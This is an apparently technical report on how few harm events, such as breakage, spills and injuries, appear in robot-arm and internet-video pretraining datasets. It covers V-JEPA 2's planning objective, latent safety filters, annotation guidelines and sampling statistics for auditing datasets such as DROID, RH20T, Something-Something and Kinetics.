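# Scarcity of harm events in video and robot pretraining data

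## What counts as a harm event, and why a robot's model needs to have seen some

Many robots now get part of their skill from pretraining, in which engineers first train a network on many recordings so that it can later learn a particular job from little data. The recordings are mostly internet videos and recordings of robot arms, usually steered by a human operator. The videos show many ways that objects and people move, while the robot recordings show what effect each motor command has. Neither source often shows something breaking or someone getting hurt, partly because people who record demonstrations try not to break things.

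The scarcity of harm events in pretraining data may leave a gap in the model. A robot that plans with a learned model avoids damage only to the extent that the model can recognise or foresee it, or an engineer has written a separate rule against it. Measuring the gap requires a definition of harm that an annotator can apply to a video clip, and some knowledge of how the model turns clips into actions.

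### Harm, near miss, task failure and hazard

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a product safety guide from two international standards bodies, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, so a knife on a worktop is a hazard even when nobody touches it.

A harm event is a narrower category, covering only recorded episodes in which an object, a robot or a person suffers damage or injury. The guide has no equivalent term, since its 2014 edition replaced "harmful event" with "hazardous event", an event that can cause harm, whether or not it does. That definition suits risk assessment, but in a count of training data it would group a clip of a dropped glass shattering with a clip of it bouncing, and a model has to tell the two apart.

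A near miss is an event in which harm was about to happen but a correction or luck prevented it. The term is broader in workplace safety. ISO 45001, as reproduced in *Incident*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), applies it to an incident that had the potential to cause injury or ill health but caused none. OSHwiki, the EU workplace safety agency's encyclopedia, also includes potential damage. The definition here requires that harm was imminent because potential harm is too loose a criterion for labelling video. Nearly every clip of a robot arm near a wine glass would meet it.

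A task failure is an episode in which the robot did not reach its goal, whether or not it harmed anything. A gripper that closes on air beside a sponge has failed its task without causing harm. If a robot puts a plate in the rack but cracks it on the way, the task succeeded and the episode is still a harm event. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated household benchmark built around this second case, because manipulation benchmarks typically define success only as reaching the goal. A robot can finish each of its 32 tasks by a damaging shortcut or by a harmless route. The simulator tracks damage to objects and to the robot itself from impact, pressure, heat, cold and liquids, so much of what it counts would never register as a collision.

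A cup that wobbles and settles is harder to classify. If it rocked a few degrees, that was ordinary contact. If it nearly fell over, and would have broken or soaked a laptop, it was a near miss that ended well by luck. Annotators need a threshold fixed in advance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) shows one way to set it. In its simulated clutter task, the robot may touch, push and tilt objects as long as none topples. The paper also separates states in which the failure has already happened from states in which it has not happened yet but no action can now prevent it. Its example of the second kind is an open bag of sweets that a robot has yanked up too fast, so that the sweets have not spilled yet but will. Leaving chance aside, a near miss is an episode that comes close to a state of unavoidable failure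 but does not enter it.

An episode is also a near miss when the person rather than the robot prevents contact, by pulling a hand away in time. The video shows only an arm moving and a hand leaving, so annotators have to judge whether the arm would otherwise have hit the hand, and two careful annotators may disagree. A model that learns only how such episodes end will learn that people move their hands away when an arm approaches.

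Papers on safety filters, components that check a proposed action and replace it if they predict harm, usually use the term "failures". This category is broader than harm events because it includes spills and topples that damage nothing, such as sweets spilt on a table. These experiments are still relevant to harm, because recognising and predicting a spill is much the same kind of problem as recognising and predicting damage, but a model's success at predicting spilt rice doesn't show that it can predict a cracked plate.

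### How a robot plans with a learned model

An encoder is a network that turns an image or clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other components use in place of the pixels. A world model takes the embedding of the present scene and a proposed action, and predicts the next embedding. A cost is a rule that gives each predicted outcome a number, with lower numbers being better. A planner uses all three to choose actions. It generates many candidate action sequences, runs each through the world model, and computes the cost of each result. The robot carries out the beginning of the sequence with the lowest cost, then the camera takes a new image and the cycle restarts.

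The policy is whatever component chooses the robot's actions, so a planner is one kind of policy. Another kind is a network trained by imitation learning (copying recorded demonstrations), which maps images directly to actions. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, consider this a structural limitation because such a policy produces a movement without estimating whether the arm will hit the door frame.

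V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, makes a good running example because its equations are few enough to search for harm one by one. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it in two stages. The first used more than a million hours of internet video without labels (self-supervised pretraining). The software cuts a clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels across two frames, and hides some of them. The encoder $E$ embeds what remains, and a second network, the predictor $P$, has to predict the embeddings of the hidden blocks:

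$$\min_{\theta,\phi,\Delta_y}\ \lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

Here $y$ is the full clip, $x$ is the clip with blocks missing, and $\Delta_y$ marks where the missing blocks were. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between prediction and target. The target comes from $E_{\bar\theta}$, a slowly updated copy of the encoder, and "sg" (stop-gradient) keeps the training step from adjusting that copy directly. The slow updates and the stop-gradient prevent the encoder from meeting the objective by giving every clip the same embedding.

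Predicting embeddings rather than pixels lets the encoder drop unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. Assran and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it probably is for most purposes. But the encoder may also drop details that matter for recognizing harm, such as how a glass shatters, because these are hard to predict too. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, trained stacks of such models in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below. In a simulated maze of rooms, the higher levels gradually lost the position of a distractor that jumped about at random, but kept the position of the agent. Their manipulation datasets showed little of this effect. These results are a reason to test whether encoders drop information about harm, but they don't prove that encoders do.

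In the second stage Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on top of it, with about 300 million parameters. They call the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". Its data were under 62 hours of video from DROID, a collection of recordings of human-operated robot arms. Each training clip has 16 frames spread over four seconds. The action $a_k$ is seven numbers, the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening between one frame and the next, and $s_k$ is the gripper's current state. The main objective is

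$$\min_{\phi}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\lVert P_\phi\big((a_t,s_t,E(x_t))_{t\le k}\big) - E(x_{k+1})\rVert_1,\qquad T=15.$$

The training objective is the error in predicting the next frame's embedding from the frames, gripper states and actions so far, averaged over the clip. A further term makes the predictor run two steps on its own output, which trains it to continue from imperfect predictions. The clips include failed attempts as well as successful ones, but the training uses no label for success, reward or damage. The frame rate is four frames a second, so a cup that falls 30 centimetres can be in the gripper in one frame and on the table in the next.

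To use the model, an operator supplies a picture of the desired result. The encoder turns it into a goal embedding $z_g$, and the planner picks the actions whose predicted embedding lies closest to it:

$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{\hat a_{1:T}}\ \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g\rVert_1$$

The search draws random action sequences, keeps the best, draws new ones around those, and repeats. With 800 samples and ten rounds, it took 16 seconds per action. With this search, robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 80% of trials.

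### What the planning rule leaves out

The rule contains no term for harm. Two plans whose final predicted embeddings lie equally close to the goal get the same score, whatever happened along the way. The rule gives some accidental protection, since the goal picture presumably shows a whole plate and a predicted broken plate would lie further from it. This protection is weak because the embedding of a frame covers a grid of 16 by 16 patches. A hairline crack would change only a few of them, and a gripper slightly out of place might change as many. If the arm bumps a person who has left the picture by the end, the score does not change. Newer planners have kept the principle, and the top level of Zhang and colleagues' stack still minimises the distance to a goal embedding.

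An engineer can add a term. In its simplest form the planner would minimise

$$\lVert \hat z_T - z_g\rVert_1 + \lambda\,\max_{t}\, h(\hat z_t),$$

where $\hat z_t$ is the predicted embedding at step $t$, $h$ is an estimate of harm and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Several versions of $h$ exist. Nakamura and colleagues train a classifier on the embeddings of scenes labelled safe or unsafe. *AnySafe* (2025) starts from an image of the unwanted state and measures how similar an embedding is to it. Zhong and colleagues add separate outputs for collision, for getting stuck and for task failure; in simulation their full system cut the share of collisions it failed to predict from 21% to 14%. They did not trust those outputs with the last word, which belongs to a fixed check of the robot's geometry and limits.

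All of these estimates are computed from embeddings, so a harm term can act only on what the embedding contains and what the predictor forecasts. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) argue in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if an encoder maps two states to the same embedding, any function of the embedding and the action returns the same decision for both. If the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, that decision is wrong for one of them, and a better classifier would not help.

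For some harms, a robot's model may not need footage. Where the danger is hitting a fixed obstacle, engineers can write the constraint down. In *JEPA-Shield* (2026), Kim, Yuceel and colleagues left a world model frozen and added two networks, one that converts its predictions into physical motion and one that marks forbidden areas in the camera image. In simulated parking of a tractor with a trailer, this shield cut the share of unsafe runs from 34.4% to zero. Learning to mark forbidden areas requires labelled images but no crashes. But nobody has a comparably simple geometric rule for a mug slipping out of a wet gripper, so the model has to have learned the consequences. Nakamura and colleagues hold that a world model needs varied data to predict them, with ordinary successes alongside aimless play or failures. Where it lacks such data, it can predict a made-up future, and a filter built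 on it can then miss the failure, according to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025).

Testing a filter also requires examples of harm. Conformal calibration, a common way to set a filter's threshold, uses the filter's scores on unsafe actions kept out of the training data to keep the chance of accepting a new unsafe action below a chosen level $\delta$. The version that Mootz and colleagues use needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ unsafe examples, or 19 for a 5% miss rate and 99 for 1%. These examples must resemble what the robot will meet in use. So even if a model could learn about breakage without footage of it, certifying the filter this way would still require some of that footage.

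### Four places where harm can be lost

Information about harm has to pass through the data, the embedding, the prediction and the cost function before it changes what a robot does. It can be lost at any of these stages, and each stage needs a very different remedy.

| Place | What goes wrong | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The recordings hold few or no harm events | Count them | Add real, simulated or generated episodes |
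| Embedding | Harmful and harmless scenes get nearly the same numbers | Train a small classifier on the frozen encoder's output | Fine-tune the encoder, add a second one, or add a sensor |
| Prediction | Harm shows up once it has happened, but the world model does not foresee it | Compare predicted futures with recordings that end in harm | Add harm and near-miss episodes with their actions, add a sensor, or set a more cautious threshold |
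| Cost | The model foresees harm and the planner gives it no weight | Offer the planner a harmful shortcut | Add a harm term or a safety filter |

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter failed in 85% of trials with only a colour camera, but lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with an infrared camera as well. Temperature hardly shows in a colour image, so the model's embedding held little information about it, and more colour video of overheated wax would probably have changed little.

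In the other experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either full of rice or empty. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only world model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that then caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the finger made that mistake once. A colour camera shows spilt rice clearly, so an assessor who tested only the encoder would have approved the colour-only robot, which would then have spilt rice on the plate.

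In the wax case, the image may lack the information, or the encoder may discard it. Mootz and colleagues point out that a second encoder can recover only what the first one discarded; if the information isn't in the image, the robot needs another sensor. They also compared using safety labels to train a classifier on top of a frozen world model, the world model itself, or a separate encoder beside it. At the same calibrated miss rate, the filter using the separate encoder rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. This was one navigation task with a ball and a block, so the result needs testing with real objects before it can be treated as a general rule.

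A loss early in the chain hides any later ones. Adding a harm term to the cost function of the colour-only wax robot would have done almost nothing, and the engineer might have concluded that the weight $\lambda$ was too small. It makes sense to check the data first for this reason, and because counting harm events takes the least work of the four tests and needs no robot.

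## Counting harm events in robot datasets

DROID, the collection of robot-arm recordings used to train V-JEPA 2's planner, is a sensible dataset to audit first because it is large, public and widely used. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch et al., 2024) reports 76,000 successful episodes, about 350 hours, which 50 people recorded in homes, offices and laboratories over a year. The team also released roughly 16,000 episodes that the operators marked "not successful", but left them out of the dataset's stated size. Failures therefore make up about 17% of the roughly 92,000 recordings.

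The operators recorded only whether the task had succeeded, so that 17% is not a rate of harm. DROID's *Exploring the Dataset*, the guide to its files, lists no field for a collision, damage or an emergency stop. Neither the paper nor the guide gives a count of harm events. To count them, an assessor has to watch the recordings, or a sample of them.

### Choosing the unit

The assessor can count harm events per episode or per hour, and the choice affects how common they appear. In NVIDIA's *DROID* (2026), a conversion of the raw recordings to a common file format, failures make up 19.8% of episodes but only 16.6% of recorded time, because the average failure lasts 17 seconds and the average success lasts 22.

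Counting by episode suits questions about behaviour, such as how often an attempt ends in damage. Counting by time is more useful for training. V-JEPA 2's planner, for example, learned from random four-second clips. If a glass breaks halfway through a 20-second episode, only about a quarter of the clips drawn from that episode will include the break. Reporting both counts takes little extra work.

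Several cameras usually film each attempt, which can inflate a count. Fang, Fang and colleagues (2023) count more than 110,000 robot sequences in *RH20T*, a dataset of robot arms doing contact-heavy jobs such as cutting, pouring and plugging things in. Khazatsky and colleagues count about 13,000 in the same dataset because they treat all the views of one attempt as a single recording. An audit should likewise count a harm event, such as a broken cup, once, however many cameras filmed it.

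A count of harm events should also specify the version of the dataset. NVIDIA's conversion of DROID has 71,907 episodes rather than 92,000, and the raw release of DROID at first lacked a fifth of its episodes because the team had overlooked them while blurring faces and copying files.

### Writing the label guide

Some clips are borderline under the definitions of harm event, near miss and task failure, so the guide needs decisions on specific cases. The five cases below are modelled on events in published robot datasets.

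| What the clip shows | Label |
|---|---|
| The gripper drops an apple on the way to a bowl | Task failure, unless the guide counts bruised food as damage |
| A cup tips over and spills onto a bare table | Task failure, or a harm event if the liquid ruins something |
| A hot soldering iron falls onto the bench | Harm event if it burns anything, otherwise a near miss |
| The arm hits the table hard and stops | Harm event if something is visibly bent or broken, otherwise "cannot tell" |
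| A person walks past behind the robot | No event, but note that a person is present |

The "cannot tell" label is necessary because a camera rarely shows a strained joint. The assessor can give the harm rate twice, once with the clips with this label counted as harm and once without them.

Labellers should watch every camera view at full resolution. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes an attempt in which grapes seem to be in the gripper from one camera, while two others show them still on the table. Small damage, such as a chipped rim, is presumably even easier to miss.

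Two people should label each clip without seeing each other's answers. The usual measure, the share of clips on which they agree, is nearly useless for rare events, since two people who mark almost nothing will agree on almost everything. A better measure looks only at the clips that at least one of them marked as harm:

$$A_+ = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

Here $a$ is the number of clips that both marked, $b$ is the number that only the first marked, and $c$ is the number that only the second marked. Suppose each marks three of 300 clips, with one in common. They agree on 98.7% of the clips, but $A_+$ is only 33%. When $A_+$ is that low, the guide needs rewriting before anyone relies on the count.

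Vision-language models, which take images and text together, may be too unreliable for this job. Navasardyan and colleagues tested how well 13 of them judged whether a robot had completed its task, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. This score averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. On assembly tasks, where the outcome can depend on whether a part is fully seated, no model scored above 0.60. One of the stronger models also tended to treat doubtful cases as successes in its written reasoning.

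Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and a newer model may do better. But damage often comes down to the same kind of small visual detail, and a model biased towards rating episodes as successful is poorly suited to auditing harm. It is more useful for picking out suspicious clips for people to watch. Sensor records can help too. NVIDIA's conversion of DROID includes measured motor torques, and RH20T has sound and force readings taken 100 times a second, so a sudden jolt or the noise of breaking glass could flag an episode. With either method, people also need to watch a random sample of the unflagged clips to find out what it missed.

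### Sampling, and what a count of zero means

Harm is probably more common among failures, so the assessor should sample failures and successes separately. If there are $N_f$ failures in the dataset, and labellers find $x_f$ harm events in a random sample of $n_f$ of them, with $N_s$, $x_s$ and $n_s$ the same quantities for successes, the estimated total is

$$\hat H = N_f\,\frac{x_f}{n_f} + N_s\,\frac{x_s}{n_s}.$$

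Suppose, hypothetically, that labellers find six harm events in a sample of 300 DROID failures and none in 300 successes. Scaling up to all 16,000 failures gives an estimate of 320 harm events (16,000 × 6/300). Because the sample is small, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval for the failure sample is wide, from about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 120 to 690 harm events among all the failures. Reporting only the 320 would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate.

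The zero among the successes needs its own treatment, since it doesn't show that they contain no harm. If a share $p$ of episodes contain harm, the chance that $n$ random episodes all turn out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an assessor draws 300 episodes from the whole of DROID and finds no harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the harm rate, or 920 of the dataset's 92,000 episodes. Lowering that limit to 92 episodes would take a sample of 3,000 with no harm, which at DROID's average episode length is about 17 hours of viewing for each labeller.

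An audit that found no harm events in separate samples of 300 failures and 300 successes could still have missed up to about 160 among all the failures and 760 among all the successes. Because there are nearly five times as many successes as failures, an audit that looks only at failures can miss most of the harm events, even though successes may well have the lower rate.

The rule assumes that episodes are sampled at random. A DROID operator typically recorded up to 100 episodes in one place over about 20 minutes before moving to another, so 300 consecutive episodes might all come from one careful operator working in three rooms.

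The rule also assumes that labellers catch every harm event in the sample. If they catch only a share $s$, the limit rises to $3/(sn)$. At 70%, a sample of 300 with no harm found would be consistent with up to about 1,300 harm events in DROID. The assessor can estimate $s$ by adding clips of known harm to the sample without telling the labellers, then measuring the share they find.

None of this necessarily applies to a model trained on part of the dataset. Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's planner on 23,000 of DROID's trajectories, including failures. They discarded videos shorter than four seconds, which may have removed some episodes that an accident had cut short. If the 1% limit did hold for this subset, the planner would have learned the effects of its actions from data containing at most about 230 harm events. Anyone assessing the planner should sample from the list of trajectories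 it was trained on.

### People in the recordings

An audit of DROID would probably find no injuries, regardless of how safely the robots moved, because people are largely absent from the recordings by design. The collection protocol lists "teleoperator in camera view" among the common mistakes it was designed to prevent. A model can therefore learn very little from the recordings about what happens when a robot arm comes near a person.

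RH20T is a better place to look, because Fang and colleagues recorded some attempts in which a person interfered with the robot, sometimes to help and sometimes to hinder. In other datasets, a visible hand may just be the operator's. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu et al., 2026), a survey of robot training data, describes equipment with a handle that the operator uses to steer the arm, so the operator's hand can appear in the training images. The operator is in constant contact with the robot, but almost none of that contact is dangerous.

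The audit should therefore report how many episodes had a person within reach of the robot's arm, because zero injuries in 5,000 such episodes would be far more informative than zero in five.

### Open X-Embodiment

Open X-Embodiment pools datasets from many laboratories in a shared format. Davison's article for IBM, *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, puts it at about 2,000 hours from 21 institutions. One of the dataset's organisers told her that most of the contributing datasets came from controlled laboratory settings. Khazatsky and colleagues give its size as 1.4 million trajectories, and Ye and colleagues give 2.4 million. None of the three sources gives a count of its harm events.

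Khazatsky and colleagues list how teams collected the larger robot datasets, and note that Open X-Embodiment includes most of them. The teams used different methods, so a single harm rate for all of Open X-Embodiment would mean little.

| Who or what moved the robot | Datasets, with number of recordings |
|---|---|
| Human operators | RT-1 (130,000), BC-Z (26,000), RH20T (13,000), MIME (8,300), BridgeData (7,200), RoboTurk (2,100) |
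| Both | RoboSet (98,500, of which 70% scripted), BridgeData V2 (60,100, of which 15% scripted) |
| Scripts or learned policies | MT-Opt (800,000), RoboNet (162,000) |

The datasets in the last row are the most likely to have kept failures. Ye and colleagues note that early scripted collection, including RoboNet's, automatically recorded failed interactions along with successful ones, and that robots running a learned policy also record its failures and recoveries. According to Fang and colleagues, RoboNet consists mainly of random movement. Because no operator steers the robot away from obstacles, these datasets probably contain more knocks and drops per hour than human-operated data. They may not contain more damage, though, because laboratories presumably give robots that run without an operator objects that survive being dropped. An audit should sample these datasets separately from the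 human-operated ones.

RH20T's outcome rating comes closest to recording harm. After each attempt, a volunteer rated it from 0 to 9. A 0 means the robot entered an emergency state, for example after a hard collision. A 1 means the task failed, and 2 to 9 grade the quality of the remaining attempts. Fang and colleagues report about ten successes for every failure.

No published figure separates the attempts rated 0 from those rated 1. Navasardyan and colleagues found 838 attempts with either rating among 12,625, and pooled them as failures. For their benchmark, they aimed to draw 75 attempts with each rating and ended up with 147 failures in total, which suggests that RH20T contains at least a few dozen emergency stops. Anyone with the dataset could get the exact number by tallying the ratings, which would be useful and take little work.

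It would still not be a count of harm events, because an emergency stop can leave everything intact and a robot can drop a mug without a fault that would stop it. The zeros are best treated as a group to sample heavily.

### Datasets that label failures

Ye and colleagues tabulate several dozen real-robot datasets and list "failure labels" for only two, RoboMIND, with 107,000 trajectories, and its successor RoboMIND 2.0, with 310,000. The table omits the outcome marks in DROID and RH20T. A harm audit could use RoboMIND's labels to find candidate events, but an assessor would have to sort the failure categories into harm events, near misses and plain task failures before counting them, because a label that explains why a grasp failed may not record whether the object was damaged.

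In other datasets the categories mostly name the step that went wrong. REASSEMBLE, a set of recordings of robot arms assembling and disassembling parts, has 516 failures among 4,551 labelled actions. Navasardyan and colleagues drew on eight types: align, pull, grasp, twist, approach, lift, release and push. RoboFAC's real-robot failures include grasping errors and deviations in position or orientation. In PhAIL, which tests a robot moving items between bins, 61 of the 67 failures that Navasardyan and colleagues sampled were timeouts. None of these categories describes a harm, so if a failed "twist" stripped a thread, the label would not show it.

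The BotFails dataset comes a little closer to labeling harm. It was introduced in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026), for which people operated a robot arm through ten tasks, from setting the table to soldering, with various anomalies added. The labels separate failures from harmless oddities such as a stranger in the background. One of the failures is a spilled cup, which would count as a harm event if the spill ruined something. But the failure category also includes ordinary handling mistakes, so it can't serve as a harm label as it stands.

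Navasardyan and colleagues count 108 failures among the dataset's 145 episodes, but they treat an episode as failed if any frame is marked anomalous. If those marks include harmless oddities, the true number of failures is lower. Either way, the proportion doesn't show how common failures are in everyday use, because the people making the recordings introduced the anomalies on purpose. Rolland and colleagues also used a second dataset, Real-π, in which a learned policy controlled the arm and one of the failures was a dropped soldering iron. Nobody staged the drop, and an iron falling on a bench is at least close to harm, but it is a single example.

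### Why robot data contain so little harm

Much of the filtering happens before recording. Operators can see a glass and steer around it, and their instructions tell them to. Seeed's *Data Collection*, a manual from a maker of robotics kits, calls for steady movements without collisions. DROID's *Data collection* guide instructs operators to finish with an empty gripper, because the robot drops whatever it is holding when it resets. It also describes a practice mode that saves no data, so the clumsiest early attempts may never reach the dataset.

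Damage is also expensive. Ye and colleagues point out that every hour of real-robot data needs hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene, and a bent gripper can stop data collection. Fang and colleagues write that poorly controlled arms easily hit their surroundings hard enough to trigger an emergency stop, and that earlier projects responded by avoiding contact or moving slowly. Both precautions also leave fewer harm events for cameras to record.

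When something goes wrong, the software makes it easy to discard the episode. Seeed tells users in its manual to re-record a clearly failed episode rather than mix it into the training data, and Trossen Robotics' *Trossen AI Data Collection UI* describes a re-record button that keeps the dataset "clean". This is reasonable for imitation learning, since a network that copies demonstrations may also copy the bad ones. Khazatsky and colleagues themselves left out the episodes marked "not successful" when they trained policies on DROID. Ye and colleagues conclude that teams often discard failures and near-failures or label them only coarsely, and want future projects to keep them.

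The failures kept in the dataset are described in less detail than the successes. *DROID Annotations*, a later release of extra labels, provides three written descriptions for each of about 75,000 successful episodes. In NVIDIA's conversion of DROID, the 57,639 successes have 53,086 distinct task entries, while the 14,268 failures share 52. An assessor therefore can't expect to find DROID's accidents by searching the descriptions for "spilled" or "broke".

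Data cleaning may remove still more harm events. Ye and colleagues combined 10,208 hours of robot recordings and automatically checked them for sudden jumps in motion, extreme values, and disagreement between commanded and actual movement. These checks and some basic validity tests marked 135 hours for exclusion. Most of that is probably faulty data, but some may be collisions, because an arm that hits something solid also stops following its commands. The excluded hours are marked rather than deleted, so an assessor could search them for harm events before collecting new data.

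## Counting harm events in internet video

Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder before the robot stage, so it learned nothing from the DROID recordings. Anything it can represent about a breaking glass or a falling person comes from the internet video and photographs used in the first stage.

The claim that internet video rarely shows harm can mean that harm makes up a small share of the footage, or that the footage contains few harm events in total. A large collection can contain many harm events even if they make up a tiny share of it. If something broke once in every 100 hours of video, most viewers would call breakage rare, but 1.6 million hours would contain 16,000 breakages. Training complicates the count because it uses some footage more often than the rest.

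### How often training draws on each source

Assran and colleagues combined four video collections with ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and tuned by hand the probability of drawing a training example from each. Something-Something v2 has short clips of people handling objects, and Kinetics has ten-second YouTube clips sorted by human action. HowTo100M has YouTube tutorials, and YT-Temporal-1B has YouTube videos of many kinds.

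The longest training run had 252,000 steps of 3,072 examples each, or about 774 million examples. The average number of times that training draws on each clip, video or image in a source is that total multiplied by the source's probability and divided by the number of items in the source.

| Source | Hours | Share of examples | Draws per clip, video or image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 168 | 5.6% | 258 |
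| Kinetics | 614 | 18.8% | 199 |
| HowTo100M | 134,000 | 31.8% | 224 |
| YT-Temporal-1B | 1,600,000 | 18.8% | 8 |
| ImageNet | none | 25.0% | 194 |

Training samples each Something-Something clip about 34 times as often as each YT-Temporal-1B video. The ratio rises to about 2,800 to one per hour of footage, because the clips last around four seconds and the videos around five minutes. Something-Something and Kinetics together make up less than 0.05% of the hours but supply 24% of the training examples.

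It makes more sense to sample each source in this mixture in proportion to its share of training examples than by hours. Sampling by hours would devote nine-tenths of the viewing time to YT-Temporal-1B, which supplies less than a fifth of the examples used to train the encoder. The photographs can be left out of the count because each is repeated as 16 identical frames during training, so none can show something falling or breaking, although some may show the aftermath.

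### Staged accidents in Something-Something

The smallest source has the best evidence against the claim. *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017) introduced the first version of the dataset, for which crowd workers received templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]", picked their own objects and filmed themselves acting the templates out. The second version has 220,847 clips in 174 classes, and its distributor, Qualcomm, lists the number of clips in each class. Judging by their names, 21 of the classes show something breaking, spilling, toppling, falling off a support or colliding.

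| Event | Classes | Clips | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking or tearing | 3 | 5,592 | Bending something until it breaks |
| Spilling or overflowing | 6 | 1,921 | Trying to pour, but missing |
| Toppling or collapsing | 4 | 2,992 | Poking a stack so that it collapses |
| Falling off a support | 5 | 5,475 | Pushing something off the table |
| Colliding | 3 | 1,777 | Two objects meet and both stop |
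| Total | 21 | 17,757 | |

The total is 8% of the dataset. Four more classes, which together have 2,694 clips, resemble near misses. The largest, with 1,321 clips, shows objects being pushed until they almost fall off something. A looser count could add about 10,000 clips from the classes for dropping things and for plain falling.

V-JEPA 2 used the training portion, which Qualcomm's *Moving Objects Dataset* puts at 168,913 clips. If clips from the 21 classes are split between the portions in the same ratio as the full dataset, about 13,600 of them were in the training portion. At 258 draws per clip, the encoder processed clips of something breaking, spilling, toppling, falling or colliding about 3.5 million times.

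The two largest sources are unlikely to match that. HowTo100M and YT-Temporal-1B together supply about 392 million examples. For most of training, each example lasts four seconds, so the encoder was trained on roughly 435,000 hours of these videos. They would need about eight such events per hour to reach 3.5 million, or slightly fewer after allowing for the longer clips at the end of training. Ordinary videos may well contain that many small knocks and falls, but they are very unlikely to contain that much damage.

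Most of the 17,757 clips don't show damage either. For example, a pen pushed off a table is usually unharmed. Of the 5,592 clips in the first row, 4,874 show tearing, but a sheet of paper torn on purpose is damaged only in a technical sense. The strongest candidates for harm events are the 718 clips, 0.3% of the dataset, in which someone bends an object until it breaks. Training would still draw on them about 140,000 times, but it would be repeating about 550 different clips.

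So the absolute number of events is high, but their variety is low. The workers knew what was about to happen and had good reason to use objects they could spare, so few of those objects are probably good wine glasses. None of the 174 classes describes an injury. The clips therefore give an encoder many examples of unsupported objects falling, but far fewer of what happens when the object is fragile or lands on someone's foot.

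### Accidents in Kinetics, and why the search missed some

Kinetics has more than three times as many examples as Something-Something, and its clips come from videos that people uploaded for their own reasons. *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) lists the first edition's 400 classes and 306,245 clips. Five classes, with 0.9% of the clips, have names that suggest a blow or a fall: "faceplanting" (441 clips), "headbutting" (640), "slapping" (465), "drop kicking" (716) and "punching person (boxing)" (483). Only faceplanting is plainly an accident, and the paper groups it under "mobility - land", along with jogging and riding a scooter.

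Later editions added a few more. *A Short Note about Kinetics-600* (2018) lists "breaking boards" and "capsizing" among its new classes. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (Carreira, Noland and colleagues, 2019) introduced "breaking glass", the most useful addition for a household robot. *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset* (Smaira, Carreira and colleagues, 2020) added clips to every class that had fewer than 700. "Breaking glass" isn't on the list of those classes, so it must already have had at least 700 clips, each from a different video.

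At about 200 draws per clip, V-JEPA 2's training would have drawn from that class more than 100,000 times. Some of those draws would have missed the break, since a four-second example covers less than half of a ten-second clip. We also can't tell from the class name how many of the glasses broke by accident. Even so, with 700 separate videos in the class, the encoder was very likely trained on some footage of glass breaking.

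The Kinetics team's search method probably limited the number of accidents in the dataset. For each class, the software ranked YouTube videos by how well their titles and other metadata matched the name of the action. It then ran an image classifier over the frames and cut ten-second clips around the two highest-scoring moments. Human annotators voted on whether each clip showed the action. This works well for actions like juggling, which may fill a whole video, but badly for events that last only a second.

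Carreira and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and give "dropping plates" as an example. When they tried that class, three or more annotators voted for only 0.57% of the candidate clips, against 92% for busking. The figure for "breaking aquarium" was 1.2%. Neither class is among those new to Kinetics-700. People may well upload many videos of dropped plates, but this search was a poor way to find them.

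### The speech filter in YT-Temporal-1B

YT-Temporal-1B has no action classes to count, so the best available evidence is how its creators chose the videos. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) introduced the dataset to train a model on images, speech and sound together. The team therefore dropped every video that lacked a 30-second span with at least 50 spoken words. They also dropped videos whose transcripts were probably not in English. V-JEPA 2 uses this filtered dataset, although it learns from neither sound nor text.

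This filter almost certainly removes accidents at a higher rate than ordinary scenes. Security cameras seldom record narration, and a ten-second phone clip of a collapsing shelf rarely contains 50 spoken words. Another check rejected videos whose four sampled thumbnails looked too much alike, which would remove much of the remaining footage from fixed cameras. The earlier dataset in *MERLOT* (2021) also excluded videos longer than 20 minutes, partly because of the cost of downloading them. Such a limit would remove most continuous recordings.

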